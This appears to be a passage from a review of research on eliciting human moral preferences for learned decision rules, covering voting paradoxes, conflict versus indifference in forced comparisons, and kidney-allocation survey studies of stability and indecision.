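If people cannot see the rule, a designer can also mislead them about it. Once the first good has gone to a, the designer could tell someone who wants an even split that the rule is ab, and someone who wants a to have everything that it is aa. Both would be satisfied until they saw who got the second good. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example from voting in which three people accept different sets of rules. Whatever the votes are, there is an outcome for which the designer can give each person an acceptable explanation, although none of the explanations describes the real rule.

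### Voting on linked issues

Populations face the same difficulty when they vote separately on issues that affect each other. Lang's *Voting on combinatorial domains* gives the example of a community deciding whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. If two of its five residents want only the pool, two want only the court, and one wants both, each proposal passes three to two. The community then builds both, although four of the five wanted just one.

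*Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) covers voting on combinations like these. In committee elections, separability means that a voter's opinion of one candidate doesn't depend on who else wins. Flanigan and Si note that researchers usually assume separability, but that many have also pointed out how separate votes go wrong when the assumption is false.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that in referendums on three propositions, the winning combination can even be the least popular one. In a paper on divided government, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give an example with 13 voters who elect a president, a senator and a representative. Each combination lists the parties in that order, with D for Democrat and R for Republican.

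| Combination | Votes |
|---|---|
| DDD, RDR, RRD | 3 each |
| DDR, DRD, DRR, RRR | 1 each |
| RDD | 0 |

A Republican wins the presidency and Democrats win the other two offices, each by seven votes to six. The result is RDD, the only combination that nobody voted for.

With four offices, the winning combination can be the exact opposite of the most popular one. Suppose three of 11 voters choose Republicans for every office. The other eight each choose three Democrats and one Republican, and the Republican for each office gets two of their votes. Democrats win all four offices by six votes to five, although nobody votes for four Democrats and the most popular ballot is four Republicans.

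Brams and colleagues also report a real example of the paradox, from how 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters voted on 28 propositions in 1990. In the 1980 national elections, the winning combination was the fourth most popular of eight, while in 1976 the most popular combination won.

They explain what counting each office separately assumes about how voters value combinations. The result is the same as if each ballot gave every combination one point for each office on which the ballot and the combination agree, subtracted one for each office on which they differ, and the combination with the most points won. A ballot for DDD gives three points to DDD, one to RDD, minus one to RRD and minus three to RRR. A ballot's value for a combination is therefore a sum of separate scores, one for each office, as in the models that learn decision rules.

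That may be true of some voters. Someone who votes for RDR may like each of those three candidates, and then RDD gives him two of them. Brams and colleagues stress that most voters wouldn't necessarily prefer one of the more popular combinations to RDD. So the paradox can arise even if every voter's preferences are separable, and the result may still be a reasonable compromise.

Inseparable preferences can cause trouble even when everyone agrees. Suppose all the residents of a town want exactly one new facility and don't mind which. To vote sensibly on the pool, they would have to guess the result of the vote on the court. If the number of residents is odd and they all toss coins for both votes, the town has only an even chance of building exactly one facility.

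One solution is to let people vote on combinations. This is easy with two proposals, but 28 propositions have more than 268 million combinations. Another solution is to hold the votes in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Once the town has approved the pool, everyone who wants just one facility knows to vote against the court.

The same approach would work for the sister. If she decided who gets the first good before considering the second, she would give the second to whichever recipient did not get the first, and the learner would arrive at ab or ba. For longer sequences, though, her early answers would still depend on guesses about the later ones. A hospital could not decide all its kidney cases this way in advance, because it doesn't know which patients will need a transplant.

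## Conflict within one person and the forced answer

Deciding cases in sequence does not help someone who is torn within a single case. Flanigan and Si's second objection to forced comparisons rests on this kind of conflict, and it applies even when all of a person's priorities are perfectly separable.

Their example is a person deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a thousand strangers or her mother. She wants to save as many people as possible and also to protect her family, and she may be unable to reach a verdict she would stand behind. If the choice were between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she would also have trouble answering, but only because she doesn't care. A forced comparison makes her answer in both cases, and the learner treats both answers as ordinary noisy preferences.

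### Evidence for each side

Suppose a doctor judges kidney patients by expected benefit and waiting time, giving each a weight of 0.5. Patient A is ahead of patient B by 0.9 on benefit and behind by 0.8 on waiting time. The evidence for A is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the evidence for B is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40.

In general, let gⱼ be the gain from choosing y over y′ according to priority j, which has weight ωⱼ. The evidence for each outcome is

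s⁺ = the sum of ωⱼ × gⱼ over the priorities that favour y

s⁻ = the sum of ωⱼ × |gⱼ| over the priorities that favour y′

Flanigan and Si use the total, r = s⁺ + s⁻, and the difference, κ = s⁺ − s⁻. The total measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference measures how strongly the evidence favors one side. She is indifferent if r is below a threshold τᵣ. Otherwise, she is in conflict if |κ| < τ_κ r, and decides for the side with more evidence if not.

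With both thresholds at 0.25 and β = 10, three pairs of patients give the following results for the doctor:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total r | Difference κ | Difference needed | State | Bradley-Terry chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.21 | Conflict | 62% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | (total too small) | Indifference | 62% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Decision for A | 98% |

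The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two options' scores, so it predicts the same 62% for the first two pairs. But the doctor might be deeply troubled by the first choice and care little about the second.

The model also allows for noise in her reports when she can report indecision. With that option, she would report conflict over the first pair about 77% of the time, choose A about 16% of the time and choose B the remaining 7%.

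The difference needed grows with the total, so conflict depends on the ratio between the two sides. At τ_κ = 0.25, the stronger side needs at least five units of evidence for every three on the weaker side. At τ_κ = 0, any advantage is enough. At τ_κ = 1, the person decides only when no priority supports the weaker side.

The thresholds also matter for the friend who cared about *a* and about sending goods where they are useful. For the second good, she has evidence of 0.20 for *a* and 0.36 for *b*. That is barely enough for her to decide at τ_κ = 0.25, and at 0.3 she would be torn. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same answers from her at both thresholds.

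Flanigan and Si prove that, with perfectly separable priorities, a person is torn between two outcomes in a case exactly when she is torn between two rules that differ only in that case. So at τ_κ = 0.3 the friend also cannot decide between the rules aa and ab. A learner who fits scores to her forced answers would report ab as her favourite, without indicating that the second good was a hard choice.

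### Simulating people who have to answer

When a learner forces undecided people to answer, what it loses depends on how they choose. Respondents often show signs of being torn, but nobody knows how they usually settle on an answer, so Flanigan and Si simulated three possibilities.

In their simulation, a rule has to choose one of five patients, each with five random features between 0 and 1. They drew 40 sets of true weights from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two features. Both thresholds were 0.25. Whenever the evidence was decisive, the simulated person answered by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 10. When it wasn't, she did one of three things:

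- toss a fair coin
- follow her heaviest priority among those that would decide the question on their own
- pick the patient whose features were most like hers

The learning algorithm was given the features and modeled every answer with the Bradley-Terry formula. For each question, it selected the pair expected to be most informative from 50 random pairs. It stopped once its estimate had barely changed for five questions in a row. When the simulated person followed the formula even while torn, the error in the learned weights was negligible.

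The three other kinds of behaviour led to errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Because the weights sum to 1, this is also the share of the total weight that the learner put on the wrong features. When people followed their top priority, the learner overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. When people favoured patients like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

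Coin tossing has no such direction, but it still misleads. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.6 on benefit and 0.4 on waiting, and compares a patient who is ahead by 1 on benefit with one who is ahead by 0.95 on waiting. The evidence is 0.60 against 0.38, which counts as conflict. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she should pick the first patient 90% of the time. If she tosses a coin instead, her answers will split evenly, and the learner will give the two patients equal scores.

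The effect on decisions looks quite different depending on how we measure it:

| What undecided people do | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour those like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret is the value lost in a typical case, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst patients. Worst-case regret is the largest loss in any possible case, as a share of the largest possible gap.

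### Small average losses and large worst-case losses

Wrong weights change a decision only when they reverse the order of the top patients. With random patients this seldom happens, and when it does, the patients are usually close in score, so little is lost. The worst case is the set of patients for which the error in the weights causes the greatest loss.

An example with two features shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the true weights on benefit and waiting are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learned weights are 0.7 and 0.3. For two patients with random features, the true and learned weights disagree only about 6% of the time, and the average loss is under 1% of the average gap between patients. But the loss can be much larger for a particular pair. If one patient has benefit 0.50 and waiting 1.00, and another has benefit 0.95 and waiting 0, their true scores are 0.70 and 0.57, while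 their learned scores are 0.65 and 0.665. The learned rule selects the second patient, whose true score is 0.13 lower, when the largest possible gap is 1.

Coin tossing has a lower average regret than following the top priority but a higher worst-case regret. Flanigan and Si explain that when someone follows her top priority, the learner exaggerates a feature she does care about, so even its worst mistakes favour patients who are strong on something important to her. Coin tossing can cause errors on any feature, including one she cares little about, which raises its worst-case regret. Favouring people like oneself does badly on both measures because one's own features may have little to do with one's priorities.

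The small average loss is a fair defence of forced comparisons. A charity that places thousands of donations a year would hardly notice a loss of 1%, and the worst case might never arise. It is a weaker defence of publishing the learned weights as a statement of what people value, because those weights are noticeably wrong regardless of the regret.

The averages also depend on patients having random, unrelated features. If the patients who have waited longest tend to be those who would benefit least, real choices will require trading benefit against waiting time much more often than random ones do, and serious mistakes could be more common. On the other hand, the learner selected its own questions, and informative questions are often close calls. Undecided answers may therefore have done more harm in the simulation than they would in a survey with random pairs.

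A deeper problem is that using regret here means assuming the person's weighted sum gives the right answer in every case, even when she is torn. If she can't choose between two patients, it isn't clear that she loses anything when the kidney goes to the one with slightly less evidence. The main problem with the forced answer is then that it looks like an endorsement she never gave. This is one reason to let people report indecision, even if doing so doesn't speed up learning.

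### Choosing without a complete preference

Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Each priority in the model is complete, but a person with several priorities can still be in conflict, and then her overall preferences are incomplete.

Danan explains in *Dissertation Abstract* (2005) that if a person's preferences are complete, choosing x over y shows that she likes x at least as much as y. Without completeness, she may have chosen x only because she had to choose something.

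Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief in economics that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They argue that we may be able to tell indifference from indecision by a person's choices. Suppose the doctor is willing to choose either A or B, and we add a third option, A+, a patient like A but clearly better. If she was indifferent between A and B, she should prefer A+ to both and stop choosing B. If she was torn, she will drop A in favour of A+ but may go on choosing B, because the considerations that favoured B still apply.

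The second pattern violates a standard consistency principle, the weak axiom of revealed preference. She was willing to choose either A or B from the pair, so the axiom requires that whenever both are available and she is willing to choose one, she is also willing to choose the other. Eliaz and Ok show that a weaker version of the axiom can support a theory of choice, with or without risk.

Forced comparisons can also preserve some trace of conflict. Suppose the evidence for B stays at 0.30 while we gradually improve A, and the doctor tosses a coin whenever she is torn. The rate at which she chooses A will stay at 50% while the evidence for A is between 0.18 and 0.50, then jump to 88%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a smooth rise over that range. A learner that repeated the right series of questions many times could detect the difference, but one that simply fits scores would average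 over it.

A person can be undecided about some pairs of options and still be consistent about the rest. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) examines people who could put off choosing. Some of them departed from rational choice only by sometimes deferring, and a model of transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most of this group better than rational choice did. (Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) In that model, a person chooses when one option is better than all the others and defers when none is.

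Flanigan and Si's model doesn't always have this property. Keep both thresholds at 0.25 and give the doctor three patients:

| Patient | Expected benefit | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, each with evidence of 0.20 for and 0.10 against. But she counts as indifferent between A and C, because A's two advantages over C provide only 0.20 in total. This is strange, since A is better than C in both respects and she can rank each of them against B.

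The intransitivity comes from the indifference threshold, τᵣ. If τᵣ is zero, the preferences on which she is decisive are always transitive. When we combine her comparison of A and B with her comparison of B and C, opposing evidence on the same priority cancels equally from both sides, which can only raise the ratio of the winning side's evidence to the losing side's. The model's account of conflict therefore fits the economic theory better than its account of indifference does.

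### One ranking or several

A person's choices can also look inconsistent because she uses different rankings on different occasions. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many rankings we need to explain a person's choices from every possible menu. A collection of rankings explains her choices if the option she picks from each menu is the best one on it according to at least one of the rankings.

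With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain her choices. Suppose she chooses b when everything is available, and each other option has a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option on top explains it. If she chooses b from a smaller menu, at least one option is missing, and the ranking with the missing option on top explains the choice. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as N grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need all N − 1 rankings, so an explanation that uses only two or three is informative.

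If a person only ever compares two options at a time, their answers can never show that they use more than two rankings. Any ranking and its exact reverse disagree on every pair, so one of them always puts the chosen option first. Those two rankings can therefore explain any set of pairwise answers, even random ones.

Pairwise answers can even hide the second ranking. In one procedure that Kalai and colleagues describe, a person does the most moral thing available unless it requires too great a sacrifice, in which case she does what is best for herself. Suppose she receives a bonus and can keep it, give half away or give it all away, and that giving it all away would be too great a sacrifice.

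| Options available | Most moral option | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, give half | Give half | Give half |
| Give half, give all | Give all (too costly) | Give half |
| Keep, give all | Give all (too costly) | Keep |
| Keep, give half, give all | Give all (too costly) | Keep |

Her three pairwise answers fit a single ranking: give half, keep the bonus, give everything away. A learner would predict that she gives half when all three options are available, but she keeps the bonus. This matters for decision rules because a rule often chooses from more options than each comparison showed. In the simulation, for example, the rule had to decide among five patients after learning from questions about two at a time.

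These rankings differ from Flanigan and Si's priorities in that only one applies to each choice. Kalai and colleagues recognize that this doesn't always capture what a person is doing. They consider a voter who orders candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle. With 100 candidates, their method needs more than 40 rankings to explain these choices. They suggest that it may be better to describe the voter as trying to balance two opposed rationales in every choice.

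### How people handle conflicting values

Tetlock (1984) studied this kind of balancing by analysing confidential interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons. He measured how far each member interpreted policy issues in more than one dimension. Moderate socialists did so most, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives did so least. He explained the pattern with a value pluralism model, in which people reason from several core values that can conflict.

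Two years later he tested a fuller version of the model. The complexity of people's reasoning about an issue depended on how important the conflicting values were to them and how close the values were in importance, much as conflict depends on r and κ in Flanigan and Si's model. People also reasoned in a more complex way when they had to justify their views to others. A person making anonymous comparisons doesn't have to do that, so she may consider fewer of her priorities than she would in front of a committee.

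Flanigan and Si build on this work and on John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson's 1994 argument that positive and negative evaluations should be measured on separate scales. On a single scale, someone with strong feelings on both sides and someone with no feelings at all would both land in the middle. The model therefore records s⁺ and s⁻ separately before comparing them.

A rival view holds that people are better at trading values off than the trolley problem suggests. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, point out that most moral dilemmas allow only extreme answers. They wrote one that allows compromise. A country is certain to win a war and can bomb the other side's civilians to end it sooner. If it doesn't bomb at all, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, almost no soldiers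 will die. Between these extremes, every four civilians killed save about six soldiers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, then

s = 6 − 1.5c

Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind forms a "rightness function" that rates every combination of c and s, and then selects the best one available. If rightness were a weighted sum of c and s, it would change at a constant rate along this line, so the best answer would nearly always be at one end. A compromise can be best only if each additional life saved on one side counts for less as more are saved on that side. For example, if rightness is c × s, the best answer is to spare 2 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers.

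They presented 21 versions of the dilemma, varying the number of soldiers at risk and the rate of exchange. Many people gave compromise answers, and their judgments satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a demanding test of consistency. Suppose somebody chooses to spare 2 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers in the version above, when she could have spared 2.5 million civilians and saved 2.25 million soldiers. It would then be inconsistent for her to spare 2.5 million civilians and save only 1.5 million soldiers in another version where her first answer was still available.

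This is good evidence that people with strong values on both sides can still have a coherent view, but it doesn't show that forced comparisons would capture that view. If rightness is c × s, it is zero at both extremes. A person with this function who had to choose between sparing every civilian and saving every soldier would find the two equal, even though she knows what she thinks is right. The linear scores that designers commonly fit would also miss her compromise.

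A decision rule can sometimes offer a compromise that a single case can't, by favouring benefit in some kidney cases and waiting time in others. But if someone wants this overall balance, the choice they prefer in one case depends on the choices made in others, and comparisons within single cases may not capture that.

Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene suggested in 2012 that some moral demands are non-negotiable, meaning that the mind cannot weigh them against anything else. On their view, people respond to trolley problems with an emotional prohibition on causing harm and a separate calculation of costs and benefits, and have no way to balance the two. Guzmán and colleagues took this to imply that nobody would ever compromise in the war dilemma. Greene replied that his theory is compatible with compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory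 still can't explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice. Both sides now accept that people compromise, but they disagree about what kind of mental process could make them do it so consistently.

But the war dilemma makes trading unusually easy because it states the exchange rate. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* objects that real situations offer no such clear figures, so it is uncertain whether people make trade-offs in them at all. Real dilemmas may also involve sacred values, which people refuse to trade and may find it offensive even to discuss trading.

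A person may refuse some trade-offs between values but accept others. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes a view on which a moral obligation sets a threshold. No gain in another value can make up for a loss below that threshold, but trade-offs may be acceptable above it. For example, a doctor might refuse to give anyone a kidney that is likely to fail, but be willing to weigh match quality against waiting time when allocating kidneys that are likely to work.

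Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their model gives such values no special status. It can imitate a strict order of priorities with rapidly shrinking weights, such as 0.8889, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, but the first priority can still be outweighed. The other four have a combined weight of 0.1111, so a patient with a strong advantage on all of them can be chosen despite a disadvantage of up to about 0.125 on the first. Someone who regards the first priority as inviolable would reject that decision.

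A score-based model can enforce a prohibition within a single case by giving the forbidden outcome an extremely low score, as long as the other outcome is acceptable. If a person thinks both outcomes are forbidden, she still has to pick one, and the model treats her answer as an ordinary preference between two low scores.

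## What an even split means: disagreement, indecision or instability

Kidney patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant and patient B would gain 20, but A has waited two years longer and has an elderly dependent. The patients also differ in weight and working hours. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put this choice to online workers in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and 53% of the answers favoured A while 47% favoured B. The respondents may have disagreed with one another, been torn between the patients, or given different answers on different days.

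Each possibility calls for a different response. Wavering averages out if the designer collects more answers. Stable disagreement is a reason to look for a fair compromise, or to give different people different rules. If people are undecided, the designer should ask them something else or leave the decision open.

### One split, three populations

Saravanan and colleagues model a single comparison by giving each person fixed chances of preferring the first outcome, preferring the second, and having no strict preference. The last state covers ties, refusals and outcomes that the person can't compare. In a forced comparison, someone in this state picks each outcome with equal probability.

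A person's lean is her chance of preferring the first outcome minus her chance of preferring the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ is the average lean
- τ is the variance of the lean across people, which measures stable disagreement
- α is the average chance of having no strict preference

The share of forced answers for the first outcome is (1 + μ)/2. An even split therefore means that μ = 0, which is true of all three of these populations:

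| Population | τ | α | Forced answers for the first outcome | Same answer when asked twice | "Undecided" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous single answers reveal μ and nothing more about τ and α than these limits:

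α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination within the limits is possible. With a 70-30 split, for example, μ is 0.4 and α could be as high as 0.6. In that case 40% of people prefer the first outcome, 60% toss coins, and nobody prefers the second, so a designer who worried about a minority of 30% would be mistaken. A better estimator couldn't distinguish this population from one in which 30% do prefer the second outcome, because both produce exactly the same data.

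Asking people the same question twice reveals τ. Let D_diff be the chance that two different people give different answers, and D_same the chance that one person gives two different answers. Then

τ = 2 × (D_diff − D_same)

In the population with two camps, two people give different answers half the time and nobody contradicts herself, so τ = 1. In the other two populations, two people also give different answers half the time, but each person contradicts herself half the time when asked again, so τ = 0 for both and repeated questions can't distinguish them. An "undecided" option can, because the share of people who choose it is α. That option alone would not distinguish the waverers from the two camps, so the designer needs both repeated questions and an "undecided" option, though each can be given to a different sample of the population.

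A designer needs more pairs of repeated answers than answers with an "undecided" option. Suppose she wants to classify one question as a case of wavering, disagreement or indecision, and τ and α are each at least 0.13 away from her chosen cut-offs. To be right with 95% probability, the paper's bound requires about 570 answers with an "undecided" option, 9,100 pairs of repeated answers and 36,000 single answers. These figures are conservative. In simulations, combining 512 single answers per question with at most 64 of each of the other kinds was enough to identify all three cases reliably. However, the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the simulations test only the mathematics and not how real respondents behave.

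Saravanan and colleagues caution that a high τ need not reflect different values, since people may differ just as stably in how they read the question. They also note that α includes people who see a tie or refuse to answer, so a high α does not show that people find the outcomes incomparable.

### Asking the same person again

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, most of them about pairs of kidney patients with randomly chosen features (46 of the 60 in the second study). Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients and their features to make participants less likely to notice the repeats.

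The stability score is the share of times a person chose the patient she chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Of the 82 people recruited for the second study, 52 gave enough answers for the analysis.

| Pair in the second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
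| Second controversial pair (A and B above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs, and individual scores on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%. In the first study, with 19 people, average stability was between 90% and 95% on the pairs the researchers had meant to be controversial, but only one of those pairs really divided people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their judgments of trolley-style dilemmas.

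These figures suggest that the near-even split over A and B came mostly from disagreement between people. Average stability was 86%, whereas people who tossed a coin on each of 20 occasions would average about 59%, since one patient usually comes out ahead by luck.

We can also put these results into the formula for τ, which neither paper does. Based on the average and spread of the stability scores, one person's two answers about A and B would differ roughly 20% of the time. Answers from two different people would differ about 50% of the time. That makes τ about 0.6, where the maximum is almost 1. This estimate is rough and may well be too high, because the thirty people who dropped out or answered too little may have been less consistent than those who stayed. Participants may also have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, whereas the formula assumes that a person answers afresh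 each time.

The remaining instability doesn't look like carelessness. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change an answer to a repeated pair less than 2% of the time. They took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer about A and B, and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Complexity alone doesn't explain the instability well either, because one of the uncontroversial pairs also differed in all five features and answers to it were 99% stable.

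Boerstler and colleagues think close calls are a better explanation. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that people were less stable on controversial pairs when the model gave the two patients similar scores (a rank correlation of 0.54). This evidence is partly circular because they fitted the model to the repeated answers too, so it would tend to give similar scores to any two patients a person wavered between, whatever the reason. Similar scores could also mean either that the person was torn or that she hardly cared, although people who hardly care have little reason to answer slowly.

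### Offering a coin toss

Participants in the stability studies had to choose an option every time, so a person who always chose A may still have been undecided. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. Two groups answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also say that a coin toss should decide.

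The second group chose the coin toss in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%. A designer who wants a winner then has to decide how to count these answers:

| Answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| With the coin-toss option, tosses left out | 89% |
| With the coin-toss option, tosses split evenly | 77% |
| Forced | 83% |

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that neither way of counting reproduces the forced answers (p < 0.01 for both). Their chi-squared test overstates the certainty because, on pooled totals like these, it treats each person's 15 answers as independent. The pattern still makes sense. If the two groups were alike, people who would rather have tossed a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so they leaned towards that patient, but less than people who were willing to decide.

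This conflicts with the fair coin in Saravanan and colleagues' model. They chose it to give forced answers the best possible chance of being informative. An appendix shows that if undecided people favour one side to an unknown degree, forced answers don't even determine the average lean. Suppose 20% of people prefer the first patient, 30% prefer the second and 50% are undecided. If the undecided pick the first patient 80% of the time, perhaps because he is at the top of the screen, he gets 60% of the answers although more people prefer the other patient.

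A near-unanimous vote can also hide indecision. McElfresh and colleagues describe two kidney patients who differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they could toss a coin instead, most preferred to. The forced answers alone would suggest strong agreement that one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney.

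People may favour a coin toss because they see too little difference between the patients, are torn, or don't want to be responsible for the outcome. They may also think a lottery is the fair way to choose. That is a definite view about how the rule should work, not indecision, so counting coin tosses probably overstates α.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out the reasons from the answers. Two groups of 132 people answered 40 random questions each, again with and without the coin-toss option. In the group that had the option, 26 people never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers compared several models of when a person would choose the coin toss:

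| When the person chooses a coin toss | People for whom the model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

For the remaining 36 people, a small neural network or one of two simpler baseline models fitted best.

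The researchers' model of conflict, in the last row of the table, was best for nobody. This model is an extreme version of conflict, so the result may not count against the idea that people are torn. It resembles Flanigan and Si's model with τ_κ = 1, where any support for the weaker side prevents a decision. Flanigan and Si describe their notion of conflict as a hybrid of the models in the first two rows, which together were best for 51 people.

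However, the model in the third row makes little sense, since nobody should need to flip a coin when one patient is a much better choice. It still fit best for 11 people, and for 31 of the 132 who had to choose. Each fit used only 20 of a person's answers, which may be too few to show why that person is undecided.

The wording of a survey's third option could also matter. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models with people on similar dilemmas, leaves open how the response format affects the disagreement and indecision people express. Its human data come mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, where people may be more or less willing than others to admit they are undecided.

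### Changing one's mind

Interviews can show how people arrive at an answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants talked through hypothetical kidney decisions and differed over which features of a patient were morally relevant. Some weighed the features against one another, some dropped features to simplify the decision, and some gave the patients points for favourable attributes. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the discussion.

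The study treats these changes as a sign that people learn what they think while they consider a case. Noise and indecision are poor descriptions of this, because a person who has thought of a better reason may be quite sure of her new answer. A learning algorithm should then give the new answer more weight than the old one.

With 20 participants, the share of people who would change their minds in such an interview could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, even if the participants were a random sample. The interview may also cause some of the changes, because explaining a choice to somebody is different from clicking on a patient. The study is good evidence that people sometimes revise their views in this way, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the instability in a survey comes from such revisions.

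Hesitant language is even weaker evidence of conflict. Someone who says "I'm not sure" may be torn, see no real difference, want more medical information or be thinking aloud. Counting such phrases could show that hesitation is common in interviews, but we would need to hear the person give substantial reasons on both sides before calling it conflict.

Other research supports the idea that hard trade-offs cause internal conflict. Flanigan and Si cite Rosas and colleagues (2019) and Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir's 1992 research on how difficult trade-offs can lead people to put off a choice. It is therefore likely that some respondents are torn, but we can't tell from this research how many of them are behind a particular split.

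### Better models of how people decide

Some apparent inconsistency may come from fitting the wrong kind of rule to people's answers. Flanigan and Si mention Cousins and colleagues (2025) among several groups that try to base models of moral choice more closely on how people think. Such models include simple heuristics, lexicographic rules (which use one feature at a time, in order of importance) and rules that first process each feature and then compare the patients in a fixed way.

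Suppose somebody thinks a transplant should give a patient at least 10 more years, but doesn't care about years beyond that. She chooses a patient who would gain 10 years over one who would gain 5, even if the second has one more child. But when one patient would gain 20 years and another would gain 15, she chooses the second because he has one more child. Under a linear score, one of these choices has to be a mistake, because five extra years always count for either more or less than one child. A model with a cut-off at 10 years fits both choices without noise.

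The interviews support this explanation, since some participants dropped features or awarded points. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* argues that linear models with stable preferences don't capture how people reason. A better model might therefore show that answers that look confused reflect a clear view.

But this can only explain inconsistency between answers to different questions, because a fixed rule, however complicated, always gives the same answer to the same question. If the model uses only the patients' features, it can't correctly predict someone's answers to a repeated pair more often than she gives her usual answer, which was about 86% of the time for A and B.

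The rule could also depend on something other than the patients' features, such as the order in which the features are listed. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled that order. Someone who decided by the first listed feature that mattered to her would change her answer whenever the order changed, so she would look unstable by their measure even though she followed one rule throughout. Inseparable priorities could also make her look unstable if she pictured different background rules on different days.

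Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same with artificial answers that followed a fixed lexicographic rule. The second study gave these results:

| Models compared | Agreement, logistic regression | Agreement, random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% | 79.6% |
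| Different people | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Artificial answers from one fixed rule | 89.3% | 88.6% |

Models trained on perfectly consistent answers still disagreed about 11% of the time, because each was trained on limited data. Real people's models disagreed about 17% of the time under logistic regression, so limited data could account for more than half of that disagreement. The small gap between the first two rows is also misleading, because the models for different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which made them more accurate and so more likely to agree.

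Random forests can represent cut-offs and other nonlinear rules, but using them didn't make a person's sessions agree any better. This is some evidence that a more flexible model wouldn't remove the inconsistency. The evidence is weak, because flexible models need a lot of data and each session had only 60 questions. A model that assumed the right kind of rule could do better with the same answers.

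### Telling the explanations apart

Existing data may already contain some of the evidence that would settle this. If a person chooses A ten times and then B ten times, her stability is 50%, the same as if she had alternated, but the order of her answers would show that she changed her mind once. Boerstler and colleagues' second study showed each repeated pair twice per session, so researchers can also compare answers from the same session with answers from different days. Someone who contradicts herself within minutes is probably wavering, while someone who is consistent within each session but not between them may have changed her mind or been in a different mood.

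A researcher could test whether people follow a fixed rule that depends on the order of the features by repeating some questions unchanged and others with the features reordered. If people changed their answers only when the features were reordered, the instability would come from the layout of the question. A proposed model of how people decide should then predict which reorderings reverse their answers.

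Existing data can't show how many people are undecided but always resolve their indecision the same way. McElfresh and colleagues used separate groups for forced and unforced answers, so they couldn't see how any particular undecided person chose when forced to. Boerstler and colleagues followed the same people over time but never let them decline to choose. Some of the people behind the estimate of 0.6 for τ could therefore have been torn every time, yet always followed the same priority. To detect them, a researcher would have to question the same people with and without the option to decline, far enough apart that they didn't remember their earlier answers.

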